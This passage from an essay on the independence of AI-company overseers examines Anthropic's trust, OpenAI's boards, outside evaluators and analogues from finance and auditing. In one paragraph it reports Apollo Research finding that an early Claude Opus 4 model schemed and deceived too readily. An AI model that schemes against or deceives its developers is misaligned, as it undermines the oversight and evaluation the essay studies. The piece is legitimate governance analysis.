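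Shah is the only original trustee still serving. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Bahl and Robinson have also left. At least nine people have held the five seats in a little over three years. Shah is therefore the only remaining trustee whom the company chose directly, but the company may still influence who serves, because each group of trustees consults it when picking the next. Consultation is weaker than a veto, but it lets management say that a candidate would be difficult to work with, and trustees who have to work with management may well listen.

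The Trust has lost the two trustees with the most experience of AI risk, Matheny and Christiano. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and astrophysics, and Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Overseers who cannot judge a test result have to rely on someone else's judgment, and management's is the most readily available. Choosing generalists can therefore produce deference even if nobody was looking for agreeable people.

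However, there is some evidence against the suspicion that the Trust screens out people who worry about AI. Ben Bernanke publicly praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A company that wanted complacent trustees could easily have found a retired official who had never endorsed such a book. Still, praising the book doesn't show that he would vote to replace directors.

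Trustees serve for one year at a time. Bernanke's previous employer went to the other extreme, since governors of the Federal Reserve serve for up to fourteen years, so that no president can threaten them with an early end to the job. A one-year term would be alarming if Anthropic decided on renewals. The trustees decide, however, so a trustee who irritates management keeps the seat for as long as colleagues want them there. Management would have to win over those colleagues, which is harder than declining to renew a contract. Short terms also make it easy to let a trustee go who never reads the papers. Nothing public suggests that any trustee lost a seat for disagreeing with the company, and the known reasons for leaving were other jobs. (One of those jobs was at Anthropic.)

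### A majority that depends on filled seats

The trustees have been slow to use the Trust's power to elect most of the board. In May 2024, Billy Perrigo reported in Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* that the Trust could elect one of five directors at that point, a second from July, and a third, giving it a majority, from November. Anthropic did not announce that Trust-appointed directors were in the majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. If the schedule held, the trustees were entitled to a majority for about seventeen months before they had one.

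The majority lasted about five weeks. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had appointed in 2024, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, as loops suggests. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, and the seat was still empty in early October. Under the certificate of incorporation in force at the time, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. So for more than four months, if the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

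Directors seldom divide so neatly, and there is no sign that the empty seat changed the result of any vote. Good candidates are also hard to find, since most people who understand the AI industry have ties to some part of it. But the case shows that a company can regain control of its board without removing or pressuring anybody, if the overseers are slow to fill a seat. Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic caused the delay, and the trustees could presumably have ended it whenever they agreed on a name. The delay is therefore one of the few pieces of public evidence about the trustees' conduct, as opposed to their incentives. It is not flattering to them, though outsiders can't tell whether they were searching carefully or were weakly committed.

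### Who can change or overrule the Trust

Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment when announcing it in 2023. To allow for corrections, it let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power. Critics thought this arrangement could leave the Trust with little real power. Even if stockholders never used their power to change it, trustees who knew about that power could decide that a serious fight was not worth starting. In 2024, Anthropic responded through its general counsel, Brian Israel, that Amazon and Google, its most powerful investors, owned no voting shares and so would not count toward any such supermajority.

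On two readings of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the Trust looks almost impossible to dislodge. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded from an earlier version that the Trust's share exists until the Trust agrees to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot disempower whoever holds the share while it exists. Loops read the September 2026 version in much the same way, finding that converting the share requires the trustees' consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock.

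The two views are compatible because the certificate protects the share, while the trust agreement governs the people who hold it. A large enough group of stockholders could leave the share untouched and rewrite the agreement to replace the trustees or change how they must use the share. Loops inferred that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A separate voting agreement, which seems to bind the Trust and might limit whom it can elect, was not public either. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal's Theo Francis also complained, in an article that Bilanz carried as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that the Trust could fill board seats and block important decisions under terms that nobody outside had seen.

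The public offering changed who could threaten the trustees. Before it, critics worried mainly about investors. Now the founders' single Class F share gives them a majority of general votes that new share sales cannot dilute, so outside investors can no longer win a general vote against them. Anthropic also created Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the founders and votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This matters because two of the founders run the company and the employees work for them. The new arrangement protects trustees well against shareholders who want more profit, but much less well against management, whom the trustees are supposed to check.

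The founders would have to agree first. The seven hold the share through a jointly owned company, and if most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, as Lichtenberg explains. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. The Trust becomes the strongest force in board elections, with no founders' bloc beside it, only after the share disappears, which may be decades away.

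The founders' economic stake is fairly small compared with their votes. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together the seven founders own roughly 10 per cent of the company, judging by the 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent, that Anthropic has put into a fund for public benefit. Each founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote. Financial disinterest therefore has little to do with who holds power over whom, since a founder who did this would be close to financially disinterested while remaining part of management.

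Anthropic argues that the arrangement protects its mission from investors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, and says the provisions for a future without the Trust's share keep flexibility in case circumstances change. If someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of that share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This will reassure anyone who trusts the founders more than the stock market, but it doesn't guard against the founders themselves being mistaken, which is the main reason for having trustees.

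A paper from Harvard's law school, as described by Fortune (2026), defends the power to end the arrangement. It favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of investors can terminate Anthropic's. Overseers whom nobody can remove are also a danger, because they might become lazy or pursue a private idea of what benefits humanity, and the public cannot vote them out. This seems right, but it only supports giving the power of removal to somebody who is neither an overseer nor overseen, and the founders hold much of that power under the structure that followed the offering.

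A trustee probably has little reason to fear being overruled in ordinary times, but more when a great deal of money is at stake. Overruling the Trust would embarrass a company that advertises it, and a listed company could not easily do it in secret. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors similarly test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

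OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows that people without any legal power can also remove overseers. Nobody had the right to dismiss the nonprofit's directors after they fired Sam Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and investors also pressed for his return. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Any Anthropic trustee considering a fight with the founders will know this story. Anthropic's employees also now have a vote, which OpenAI's employees did not.

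### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The near-total overlap of OpenAI's two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors. If the company's board approved a dangerous release, the Foundation's directors would have to condemn a decision that nearly all of them had made, and then remove themselves from the company's board. Altman, the company's chief executive, also sat on the Foundation's board at the October 2025 restructuring, and that board chooses the directors who can dismiss him.

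The attorneys general of California and Delaware saw this difficulty and gave OpenAI a year from its restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, to find a director besides Zico Kolter who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment was public by 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He is a director of the Foundation but, as Stokel-Walker reports, only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so OpenAI appears to have met the requirement on time.

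Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants agreement. On joining, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's own safety practices. He had also been one of the first trustees at Anthropic, so both companies have appointed the same expert, who is worried about AI risk, to check them. These appointments weaken the claim that selection always favors agreeable people. But a single appointment has limited effect, because on a full Foundation board the directors who serve on both boards can outvote the two who serve only on the Foundation's.

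Overlap is useful because people who sit on both boards hear what the company's directors hear. Christiano's observer role is a sensible compromise, since he can listen to the company's directors without sharing responsibility for their decisions. Seats like his give the Foundation most of the benefit of overlap with far fewer drawbacks, and there seems to be no reason why more of its directors could not hold them.

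Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, thinks the agreements with the attorneys general are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreements try to address this by requiring those directors to attend yearly training on their duties to each board. Training may help directors who are confused about their duties, but it will do less for those who understand them and find it awkward to overrule their own decisions. The agreements also require most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence, as the campaign Not For Private Gain notes. The campaign has asked OpenAI to disclose which directors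 it counts as independent and by what standard.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

The best-known evidence on selection in ordinary companies is *Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen. They studied large American companies from 1996 to 2010 and calculated the share of each board's directors who were "co-opted", meaning they had joined after the current chief executive took office. The average was around one half. A second version of the measure gives more weight to directors who have served longer, on the theory that they have more influence.

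Boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor performance. They also paid the chief executive more, without a matching increase in how closely pay depended on results, and their companies invested more. Coles and colleagues found that the share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive explained the quality of a board's monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors did. Independent directors who joined later behaved somewhat as if they were not independent. They had all passed the usual independence tests, so those tests do not capture a difference linked to how directors are appointed.

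However, co-option rises with a chief executive's time in office, and those who stay in office tend to be good at the job. A good chief executive might have a bad year one time in five, and a poor one three times in five. If a board hires someone who is equally likely to be either, a bad first year lowers the chance that they are good from one half to one quarter, and a sensible board may dismiss them. Five good years would instead raise the odds that they are good from even to 32 to 1, because each good year doubles the odds. A bad sixth year would then cut the odds to about 11 to 1, which is still a 91 per cent chance, so a sensible board would keep them. After five years of retirements and replacements, that board would also contain many co-opted directors. An outsider would see a co-opted board tolerating poor performance, even though no director had deferred more than the evidence justified.

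In an earlier model by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, from *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), successful chief executives are hard to replace and use their bargaining power to get less independent boards. Success then causes both the friendly board and the secure job. Coles and colleagues controlled for each chief executive's tenure and tried several other ways around this problem, and their main results held. But boards know much about a chief executive's record that researchers can't observe. The study by Coles and colleagues is therefore reasonably good evidence that co-opted directors monitor less, but only weak evidence about how much of the difference is undue deference.

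Its measure does not fit AI companies well. Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive since its founding, so every director counts as co-opted, including those whom the trustees elected and on whom he had no vote. The same would be true of any company that its founder still runs. Of the OpenAI Foundation's directors at the restructuring, only Adam D'Angelo had joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. The score is near 100 per cent partly because directors who had tried and failed to dismiss Altman left the board. Their departure is a stronger reason for concern than the score, because their successors owe their seats to a settlement in which he kept his job.

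### Evaluators who need an invitation

Outside evaluators have no seat to lose, but they can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. They may also depend on the developer for payment or permission to publish, and an evaluator can be independent in one of these three respects and dependent in another.

METR has gone furthest in removing money from its relationship with AI companies. It says it takes no payment from them for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. It still needs the companies to invite it. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) discloses that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication because the company had shared sensitive information. The report adds that METR's other published reports had not needed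 such approval. METR may well have been right to accept OpenAI's veto in exchange for better information, but readers of the report cannot know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their users and developers, and the public often learns of its findings from the developers' own documents. The clearest example is Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published the advice and wrote that it had largely fixed the problem in later versions. The system card does not state what, if anything, Anthropic paid Apollo. In this case an evaluator gave a client unwelcome advice, and the client published it and kept working with the evaluator. This counts against any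 simple theory that needing access makes evaluators timid. However, the advice concerned a version that Anthropic could still change, and an objection to the finished model a week before release would have been a harder test.

Taxpayers fund government testers, who therefore don't need to please a paying client and can't go bankrupt if a company stops working with them. But Britain's AI Security Institute began without any legal right to test models, and in April 2024 Politico reported, in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball*, that several leading developers had still not given it access before release. When the institute published results from five models the next month, it identified them only by colours. It has since tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and published reports that named the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation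 (CAISI) inherited voluntary agreements that its predecessor signed with the same two companies in August 2024, which provide for access to major models before and after release. A company could still stop cooperating, and if several did, an institute whose purpose is to test the newest models would have very little to do.

A missing evaluation is also easy to overlook. People notice when a listed company publishes accounts without an auditor's report, but if a developer releases a model that METR has not tested, most people will never ask why, and METR may have had no time for it anyway. OpenAI's commitments on this point have become looser. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of its safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, it says only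 that it "may solicit and obtain input", as Not For Private Gain points out. Breaking the second document can bring penalties under California's law, so the firmer commitment is harder to enforce than the weaker one.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, with access closer to an employee's than to a customer's. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the October prospectus, Anthropic is willing to have them even if its competitors do not, but will adopt the rest of a set of measures for "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry does. Embedding should make evaluators much better informed. Someone working near the hacking tests could have seen in May that agents were using a message board, instead of reading about it in August. But embedding also makes evaluators more dependent on the company's goodwill, because the company can quickly end the evaluation by revoking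 their access. Their independence depends heavily on who chooses them, how long they stay, and whether they can publish without approval.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, in western India, comes closest to showing what changes when an inspected party no longer picks its inspector. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state's regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for some plants and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

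Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years. They chose the auditor for each of these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered proper measurement and a modest profit. Soon after the audits, engineers visited a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings. The remaining plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Independent engineers checked a sample of those readings too, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

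Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when 59 per cent did. Reported readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an honest report to the regulator.

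Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for plants assigned to them by lot than for plants that hired them and could replace them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This makes the Gujarat study mainly evidence about renewal, payment and checking. It contains little evidence about what happens when a company selects people who already agree with it.

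The experiment also cannot show how much each change contributed, because the changes happened at the same time. Plants in the new system could no longer choose or pay their auditors, and the auditors knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. Perhaps the lottery would have achieved little if plants had still paid the fee, or perhaps the repeat visits caused most of the improvement. Overseers of AI companies tend to have some of these protections and lack others, and the experiment is least informative about such cases.

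| | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who repeats the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody, as a rule |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | A central fund | Engineers, at a random sample of plants |
| METR | The developer, by granting access | METR's donors | Other evaluators, if the developer admits them |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The developer, by agreeing to cooperate | Taxpayers | Other evaluators, if the developer admits them |

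METR and the government institutes, AI's main evaluators, take no fee from developers but still need their invitation. No plant in Gujarat tried this combination. If payment corrupted the auditors there, the evaluators have already solved most of the problem, but they have solved little of it if the cause was the plant's freedom to hire someone else the next year. The repeated measurements may be the easiest part to copy, because a second team can run the same test on the same model within days, though it would also need the developer's permission.

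## Social ties and shared belief in the mission

An overseer with no equity in an AI company may still defer to its management because of friendship or a shared belief in its mission. Choosing overseers by lottery would stop management from picking them, but in a small field the lottery might select someone who has been friends with an executive for ten years. Neither of them would think of the friendship as a payment, but the overseer may still find it awkward to report a safety problem. An overseer who has never met the executives can also defer if they believe that the world badly needs the company's technology and that public fear keeps delaying it. A safety problem will then seem minor compared with the good the technology would do.

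Tennis is a personal tie, and the view about families is a shared belief. A personal tie ends if the agent retires, and the buyer can avoid it by hiring a stranger, but a shared belief can outlast a change of agent because the stranger may hold it too. Overseers of AI companies can have both personal ties to management and a shared belief in the mission without owning shares.

### Identification, status and relationships

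In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak tried to explain why American bank regulators, many of whom seemed sincere, so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that an industry can get the results it would get by buying its regulators if they come to share its unspoken assumptions about the world, which he called cultural capture. It works through three channels: regulators more readily accept a view from people they regard as part of their own group (identification), people they look up to (status), and people they know socially (relationships).

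Kwak uses "capture" loosely enough to include cases in which the industry may be right. The channels he describes explain why overseers defer, but whether their deference is capture depends on whether it lasts and whom it serves.

As evidence of identification, Kwak cites an experiment in which trainee Swiss army officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. The army had formed the platoons at random, so the trainees had not chosen people like themselves. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff from a new consumer protection agency. An employee of the bank's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" when a bank executive mistook the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

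The best AI example is probably Ben Bernanke's role at Anthropic. When he became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic announced that he would also contribute to its economic research and other work. A trustee who helps a company's staff with their research can easily start to think of them as colleagues. Trustees' public praise is weaker evidence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar credited Anthropic's leaders with "genuine commitment" on joining the Trust in January, and Zach Robinson, on leaving, said he was grateful that the company remained with leaders who cared deeply about its mission, according to Anthropic (2026). But welcome announcements rarely include criticism, and Robinson may have been right, since he had watched those leaders for more than two years.

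Status can influence people even when it is plainly irrelevant. In an experiment Kwak describes, researchers named some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also mentions a society in which people listen to great turtle hunters on public affairs. People may likewise defer to an AI researcher on whether a model's risks are acceptable, which is not a technical question, because the researcher knows how the model works.

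Kwak thinks status matters most when people find it hard to judge for themselves. Bank regulators who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model still knew that famous economists supported it. A trustee from global health or central banking is in a similar position when an AI researcher explains why a worrying test result is harmless. But Anthropic's trustees have plenty of status themselves. Bernanke has a Nobel Prize, and Chris Stubbs shared a Breakthrough Prize in physics. Neither seems likely to be awed by a rich executive, though both might reasonably defer to an expert.

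As evidence of how relationships influence people, Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers, whose speed depended on how fast the colleagues sitting behind them worked, but only if they often shared shifts. People seem to care about the opinion of those who can see them and will meet them again. A trustee meets Anthropic's executives often, and seldom meets anyone who represents the people a model might harm. This closeness is partly deliberate, because the trustees advise the company as well as check it. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, wrote that it was meant to combine a degree of independence with "a close working relationship".

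Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Dario Amodei and others before the Trust existed. Stubbs has ties through Harvard, where he is a professor. As an adviser to its largest faculty, he helped obtain access to Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). His successor in that role had just spent a year on leave working with Anthropic. Cuéllar, now an Anthropic executive, belongs to the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, so an executive of the company Stubbs oversees also helps govern the university that employs Stubbs.

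When the newspaper asked Stubbs for comment, he referred its questions to Anthropic. That looks odd for an overseer, though the Trust may have had nobody to answer them. These ties can make Stubbs look less independent, but nothing public suggests that they have affected what he does as a trustee.

### Directors, auditors and supervisors

Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that his theory is hard to prove, because regulators always have several reasons for a decision and data on, say, whose children go to school together hardly exist. But other researchers have measured some ties of this kind.

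In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined the independence of boards at large American companies. The usual definition of an independent director rules out financial and family ties to the chief executive or the company. Hwang and Kim also ruled out social ties, such as having gone to the same university. This reduced the share of boards that counted as independent from 87 per cent to 62 per cent.

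Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less than boards that passed only the usual one. They also linked pay more closely to performance and were more willing to replace the chief executive after poor results. The study did not assign companies to either group, however, so a powerful chief executive might have obtained both a friendly board and a large salary. The measure is also crude, because two graduates of the same university may never have met, though errors like that usually make a real effect look smaller. The study is decent evidence that social ties matter to boards, but not direct evidence of how they affect decisions on safety.

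Charitable donations can create a similar tie. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* reports that chief executives received more excess pay at companies that gave to charities linked to the directors who set that pay. Kahn reports that Anthropic said in October it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund that would donate to philanthropic organisations. Two trustees, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, run nonprofits. Nothing public suggests that the fund will support either nonprofit, but a trustee who owns no shares can still run an organisation that would welcome a donation from the company.

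Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer surveyed 257 practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (2007), asking how close they felt to their clients. American rules forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit, but the auditors still identified with their clients. Those who identified more strongly were more likely to accept the client's position in a disagreement. Auditors who were more experienced or identified strongly with their profession were less likely to give way. An overseer's loyalties can therefore make deference to management more or less likely.

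Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan found something similar among Dutch financial supervisors in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014). Supervisors who had worked longer in the financial sector identified with it more, and those who identified with it more performed worse as supervisors. Both studies use questionnaires, so it is hard to tell whether the identification or the weak oversight came first. An auditor who has given way to a client for years may start to feel close to that client because feeling close is more comfortable than feeling weak. Unlike the Dutch supervisors, the auditors also belonged to firms that depended on clients' fees.

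### The Stanford professors and Oracle

In January 2001, Larry Ellison, chief executive of the software company Oracle, sold nearly $900 million of its shares. Weeks later Oracle announced that it would miss its earnings forecast, and its share price fell sharply. Shareholders sued Ellison and three other directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they had traded on inside information. Oracle appointed a special committee of two directors, who had joined the board after the sales, to decide whether to pursue the claims. Hector Garcia-Molina, a computer scientist, and Joseph Grundfest, a legal scholar and former securities regulator, were both professors at Stanford.

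The two professors produced a report of more than a thousand pages and asked the court to end the suit. They had tenure, and nobody suggested that Ellison had paid them for their conclusion. But one of the accused directors, Michael Boskin, was a Stanford economist who had once taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, was a Stanford graduate and a generous donor. Ellison had given the university millions and had discussed giving it much more.

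In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), Leo Strine, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to end the suit. He accepted that the professors had no material financial stake, but reasoned that people also act from friendship, collegiality and a wish to belong. The committee had to consider accusing a colleague and two benefactors of a serious wrong, and its members would then have to go on working at the same university. Strine concluded that these thoughts could influence a decent person, perhaps without that person noticing.

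Strine found that the committee had not proved its own independence, as the law required, because the professors' ties left too much doubt. The committee's report had also left out many of those ties, which hurt its case. He did not find that the professors had acted dishonestly. A year later, in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors' friendship with Martha Stewart did not, on its own, cast enough doubt on their independence. There, the law presumed that the directors were independent, and the shareholder had to overcome that presumption. Whether a similar friendship defeats a claim of independence can therefore depend on which side has the burden of proof.

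The outcome of the case is a reason not to infer overseers' conduct from their social ties. The lawsuit went ahead, and in 2004 Strine ruled for the defendants because the evidence did not support the claims. He had earlier found that the Stanford professors were not legally independent, but he reached much the same conclusion as they had. Ellison separately settled a California suit over the same sales by agreeing to give $100 million to charity, without admitting wrongdoing.

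Like them, Stubbs has no financial stake but has ties to an executive through his university. His position is less difficult because he is not investigating Cuéllar for wrongdoing. His independence would be tested only if the trustees had to judge something for which Cuéllar was responsible.

### The New York Fed

Bank examiners at the Federal Reserve are not allowed to own shares in banks. Yet they have not been among the more stubborn overseers in finance, which suggests that barring overseers from holding equity is not enough to prevent deference.

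In 2009, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and gave Dudley his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* that year. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, that the search for consensus weakened their findings, and that the New York Fed deferred too much to the banks it supervised. One person told him that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen regulatory capture set in.

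The New York Fed then hired specialists it expected to be more outspoken. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined in late 2011 and worked inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superior pressed her to soften that finding, and the Fed dismissed her after seven months in the job. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published parts of them in September 2014.

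The recordings cover a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares for a while, which made Santander look financially stronger to its regulators. The senior Fed official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". The contract seemed to require Goldman to check that the Fed had no objection, and Goldman had apparently not done so. But the officials raised this only gently when they met Goldman's executives. Afterwards, one official worried about putting Goldman on the defensive and discouraging it from disclosing such deals in future.

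The Fed needed information from Goldman, so its examiners had reason to worry that being tough would make the bank share less. But an examiner who stays gentle to keep the information coming may never use it for anything the bank would dislike.

The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it encouraged examiners to speak up and had dismissed Segarra only for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts of interest. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the guidance she relied on did not have the force of law, so the court never decided whether she was right about Goldman. The Santander deal may also have been legal, which would have limited what tougher officials could do.

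A dismissed employee made the recordings, and journalists selected what the public heard. Beim's report is stronger evidence, because the Fed commissioned it as a review of itself and he finished it before Segarra arrived. Together they strongly suggest that a ban on shareholding does not prevent deference. The cause of the deference is less clear, since the examiners may have liked the bankers, shared their outlook, hoped to work for them, or feared their own bosses.

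All of this happened within the Federal Reserve System while Bernanke chaired its board, from 2006 to 2014, although the New York Fed has its own president. He has had a better chance than most trustees to learn how honest examiners become lenient with a bank.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

An AI overseer with no friends in management can still defer to it out of a belief that the company's commercial success helps make AI safer. Anthropic expressed part of this belief when it announced the Trust in 2023. It wrote that its ability to do effective safety research "depends on building frontier models", meaning models as capable as any in the world, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. It also argued that it must remain a viable company to encourage a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to be safer.

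The argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part. The outcome will be better if careful companies are among the leaders, because they can study the most capable models and influence how everyone else behaves. On this view, staying among the leaders takes money and speed, so anything that slows a careful company down helps less careful rivals. Dropping a safeguard this once to avoid delay may therefore seem to serve safety.

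Much of this is reasonable. If careless rivals are close behind, a delay can do more harm than good, and an overseer who ignores them is making a mistake. But even then, the value of being at the frontier does not settle whether a particular release should go ahead on a particular day.

Suppose AI would cause a disaster with a probability of 10 per cent if a careless company leads and 6 per cent if the careful one does. Suppose also that delaying a model by a month cuts the careful company's chance of leading from 50 to 48 per cent. The delay then raises the risk of disaster by 2 per cent of the 4-point difference, which is 0.08 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 1,250. If fixing the model reduces the risk by more than that, the company should wait, even if every premise of the frontier argument is true.

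The argument for staying at the frontier depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, and each exception reduces that advantage. Overseers can easily miss this if they weigh each exception against the full 4-point difference in risk. If each dropped safeguard raises the company's own risk of disaster by half a point, management may think the increase is worth accepting to stay at the frontier, and the overseer may agree. After eight such decisions, the company's risk has risen from 6 to 10 per cent. It is now as dangerous as its rivals, and its presence at the frontier no longer makes anyone safer.

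The argument for continuing becomes impossible to refute if an overseer treats every possible fact as support for it. On this view, the company must hurry to catch up if rivals are ahead, and if they are behind, it must protect a lead that gives it time for safety work. Signs that a new model is dangerous are all the more reason for careful people to study it before anyone else does. To avoid this, the overseer could ask management to write down, before the next model exists, which test results would make the company stop even if no rival did.

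In 2023, Anthropic made a promise of roughly that kind, saying it would not train more powerful models unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training, given how fast competitors were moving. This may well be true. But a promise to stop is only useful when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is the most predictable reason it would. A trustee who already accepted the frontier argument would have had little reason to object.

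In June, Anthropic suggested that a slowdown would help societies cope with AI if its global peers agreed to one and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). This counts against the cynical view that the frontier argument is only an excuse, because a company that wanted an excuse would have little reason to suggest a slowdown. But no company can meet those conditions alone, so the trustees can't use them to decide when Anthropic should stop on its own.

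Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's prospectus on similar grounds. As he reads it, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This could be both the most dangerous work Anthropic does and the work that the frontier argument most strongly supports. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated in the prospectus how much it would give up for safety, because it wanted to sound normal to investors. If he is right, its executives may be more willing to stop than their public documents suggest, and the trustees may know this.

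In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part of his work was telling cultural capture apart from ideology. The frontier argument raises the same difficulty, because a trustee might have believed it for a decade before meeting anyone from Anthropic or might have absorbed it over dinners with the executives. Both trustees would vote the same way, and the one who came to the argument without the company's influence would be no better placed to notice when it fails.

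### When belief makes overseers stricter

Belief in a mission can also help people resist pressure. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, often cited as an agency that industry has not captured. People who choose to work there tend to care about the environment and expect themselves to protect it from polluters. Similarly, the auditors who identified with their profession were less willing to give in to clients. In 2023, OpenAI's directors, who believed in its mission, dismissed its chief executive.

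Overseers committed to AI that benefits humanity can judge the company by that standard. They largely give up the standard if they are committed instead to the view that this company's success will benefit humanity, because trading safety for success then no longer looks like a sacrifice. The two commitments are easy to confuse, especially for trustees whose formal purpose is the same as the company's.

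AI overseers also mostly lack the kind of numerical limit that environmental regulators can often use to judge the smoke from a chimney. Anthropic, for example, describes its mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Two people can sincerely and fully agree with this mission and still disagree about whether to release a model. If the trustees have no more specific standard of their own, they may end up using management's.

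The people who apply the standard have changed a good deal since 2023.

| Trustee | Time on the Trust | Background when appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Policy research, at RAND |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to 2024 | AI alignment research |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to about January 2026 | International development |
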